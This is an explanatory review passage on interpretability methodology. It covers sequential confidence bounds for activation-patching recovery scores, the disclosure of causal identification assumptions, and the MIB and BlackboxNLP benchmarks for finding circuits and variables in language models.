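In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats a recovery score as an average over a population of inputs and interventions that the researcher must specify. In one experiment, he removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits. He then replaced some of the remaining units' values, in both the original and the reduced network, with values from another image. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, so a claim that the reduced network is faithful means little without the replacement rate.

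Any score between 0 and 1 has a simple margin of error that depends only on the number of tests *n* and the accepted error rate *δ*:

*margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)*

For *δ* = 0.05 and 100 prompts, the margin is ±0.14. That margin is valid only if the researcher chose the number of prompts in advance. Someone who checks after every ten prompts and stops once the lower bound passes 0.90 has many chances to stop on a lucky streak.

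Asiaee's solution is to divide the error rate among all possible stopping points, so that the bound after *n* tests uses only

*δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)*

These shares add up to *δ* however long the experiment runs, so with 95% confidence every bound holds at once and the researcher can stop at any time. Covering all the bounds at once requires a wider margin, ±0.26 at 100 prompts.

A second method gives narrower bounds when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the average, it simulates a gambler who bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. The method rules out every value for which the gambler reaches that amount.

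Partway through testing, researchers may also want to focus on interventions they suspect will fail. Suppose one type of intervention makes up 10% of the stated population, but the researcher now uses it in 40% of tests. Each of those results then gets a weight of 10/40, or 0.25, and each of the others gets a weight of 90/60, or 1.5, so that the estimate still applies to the original population. The researcher must choose the sampling rates before seeing the next result and keep drawing some tests from the original population so that no weight becomes too large.

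On the John-and-Mary sentences, Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 Small, with average recovery between 0.959 and 0.972. Showing that the 13 heads recover at least 0.90 took 102 prompts with the betting method and 1,875 with the simpler one. A set of just three name-copying heads reached the same threshold after 110 prompts. In five matched runs on the digit network, confirming a high rate of agreement took a median of 3,800 tests when the sampling used past failures to concentrate on likely ones, compared with 1,217 for ordinary random sampling.

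The method needs bounded scores, so Asiaee counts recoveries below 0 as 0 and those above 1 as 1. This can make a patch look more effective than it is. If a patch recovers 0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, its true average is 0 but its adjusted average is 0.25. Recoveries do fall outside this range in practice. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), patching three layers of a Pythia model recovered between 95.3% and 116.8% on held-out runs. Asiaee also stresses that a tight bound does not show that the score measures the right thing.

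### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

A precise recovery score supports a claim about the network's mechanism only under further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching. The chosen components must account for all causal routes, the patch must not open a dormant route, and the score must capture the behaviour in question.

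One audit examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. The papers were chosen deliberately, and one person coded them. None had a section setting out its assumptions, though six discussed some of them and four stated none. None tested whether an assumption was false, but three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as enough to support a causal claim, and three more did so in part.

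Two people then coded 30 papers. They found no dedicated section in any paper and counted 19 to 26 that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements. This larger audit is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. They also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed the assumptions. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, but it can't show how common the problem is.

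Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association
- name the strategy that supports a causal claim
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
- for each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed

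Lin and Liu also answer three objections. They reply to those who see interpretability as engineering and not causal science that authors can avoid causal language. Some may find formal disclosure premature, but Lin and Liu say they require no particular causal framework, only the assumptions that an intervention already relies on. They concede that such sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to look for substance. That risk seems real, since writing "we assume no dormant pathways" takes no effort. The fourth item is the most useful because authors can meet it only by providing something that could prove them wrong.

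### Benchmarks for finding components

The benchmark *MIB* uses shared tasks to test methods for finding components, and some of its test data is private. On the John-and-Mary task, the private sentences use names and objects that do not appear in the public ones.

One track scores circuits by replacing everything outside a circuit with activations from a paired input and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this for circuits of many sizes, so a method's score doesn't depend on a single favourable size. Mueller and colleagues report two summaries, one measuring how well the circuits perform and the other how closely they match the full model, including its mistakes. The best method overall estimates each connection's effect from gradients averaged over several steps between the two inputs.

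Patching every connection exactly did not always give the best results. On the second summary, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score about 0.7, it scored 0.02 for GPT-2 Small and 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. In the small network with a known circuit, its AUROC for finding the true connections was 0.28, compared with 0.44 for randomly assigned scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests connections one at a time.

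The other track looks for variables inside a vector, such as a city's continent. It swaps the variable between two inputs and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from the desired answers, did best. For continents in Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 75% across layers, compared with 66% for individual neurons and 64% for sparse autoencoder features.

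Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a follow-up competition on the same benchmark. For circuits, averaging several methods improved results, as did dropping connections whose effect changed sign when the researchers resampled the prompts. No method scored best on both summary measures. For variables, nonlinear methods raised the average score for continents in Llama 3.1 8B from 75% to as much as 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model does not contain, as Sutter and colleagues had shown in untrained networks.

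Neither study tests whether a high score predicts success on neutral inputs, where nothing in the prompt calls for the rule. The paired inputs usually call for the same task with a different answer, as when two multiple-choice questions have different correct letters. The cities test comes closest, because half of its paired inputs ask about a different property. Changing a city's continent, for example, should not change answers about its language. This checks for side effects but does not switch on a rule in a neutral input. In the variable track, Mueller and colleagues also discard examples that the model gets wrong, so those scores can't show why a model sometimes fails to follow a rule.

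There is only indirect evidence on whether the rankings carry over. Mueller and colleagues note that sparse autoencoder features also did poorly on AxBench, a steering benchmark that does involve adding a behaviour to unrelated requests. But *SAEs Are Good for Steering* attributes such results to poor feature selection, so the agreement may reflect how researchers selected features rather than how useful the features were. A direct test would take the components each method ranks highest, activate them on neutral prompts, and check whether the methods with the best benchmark scores also produce the behaviour most often.
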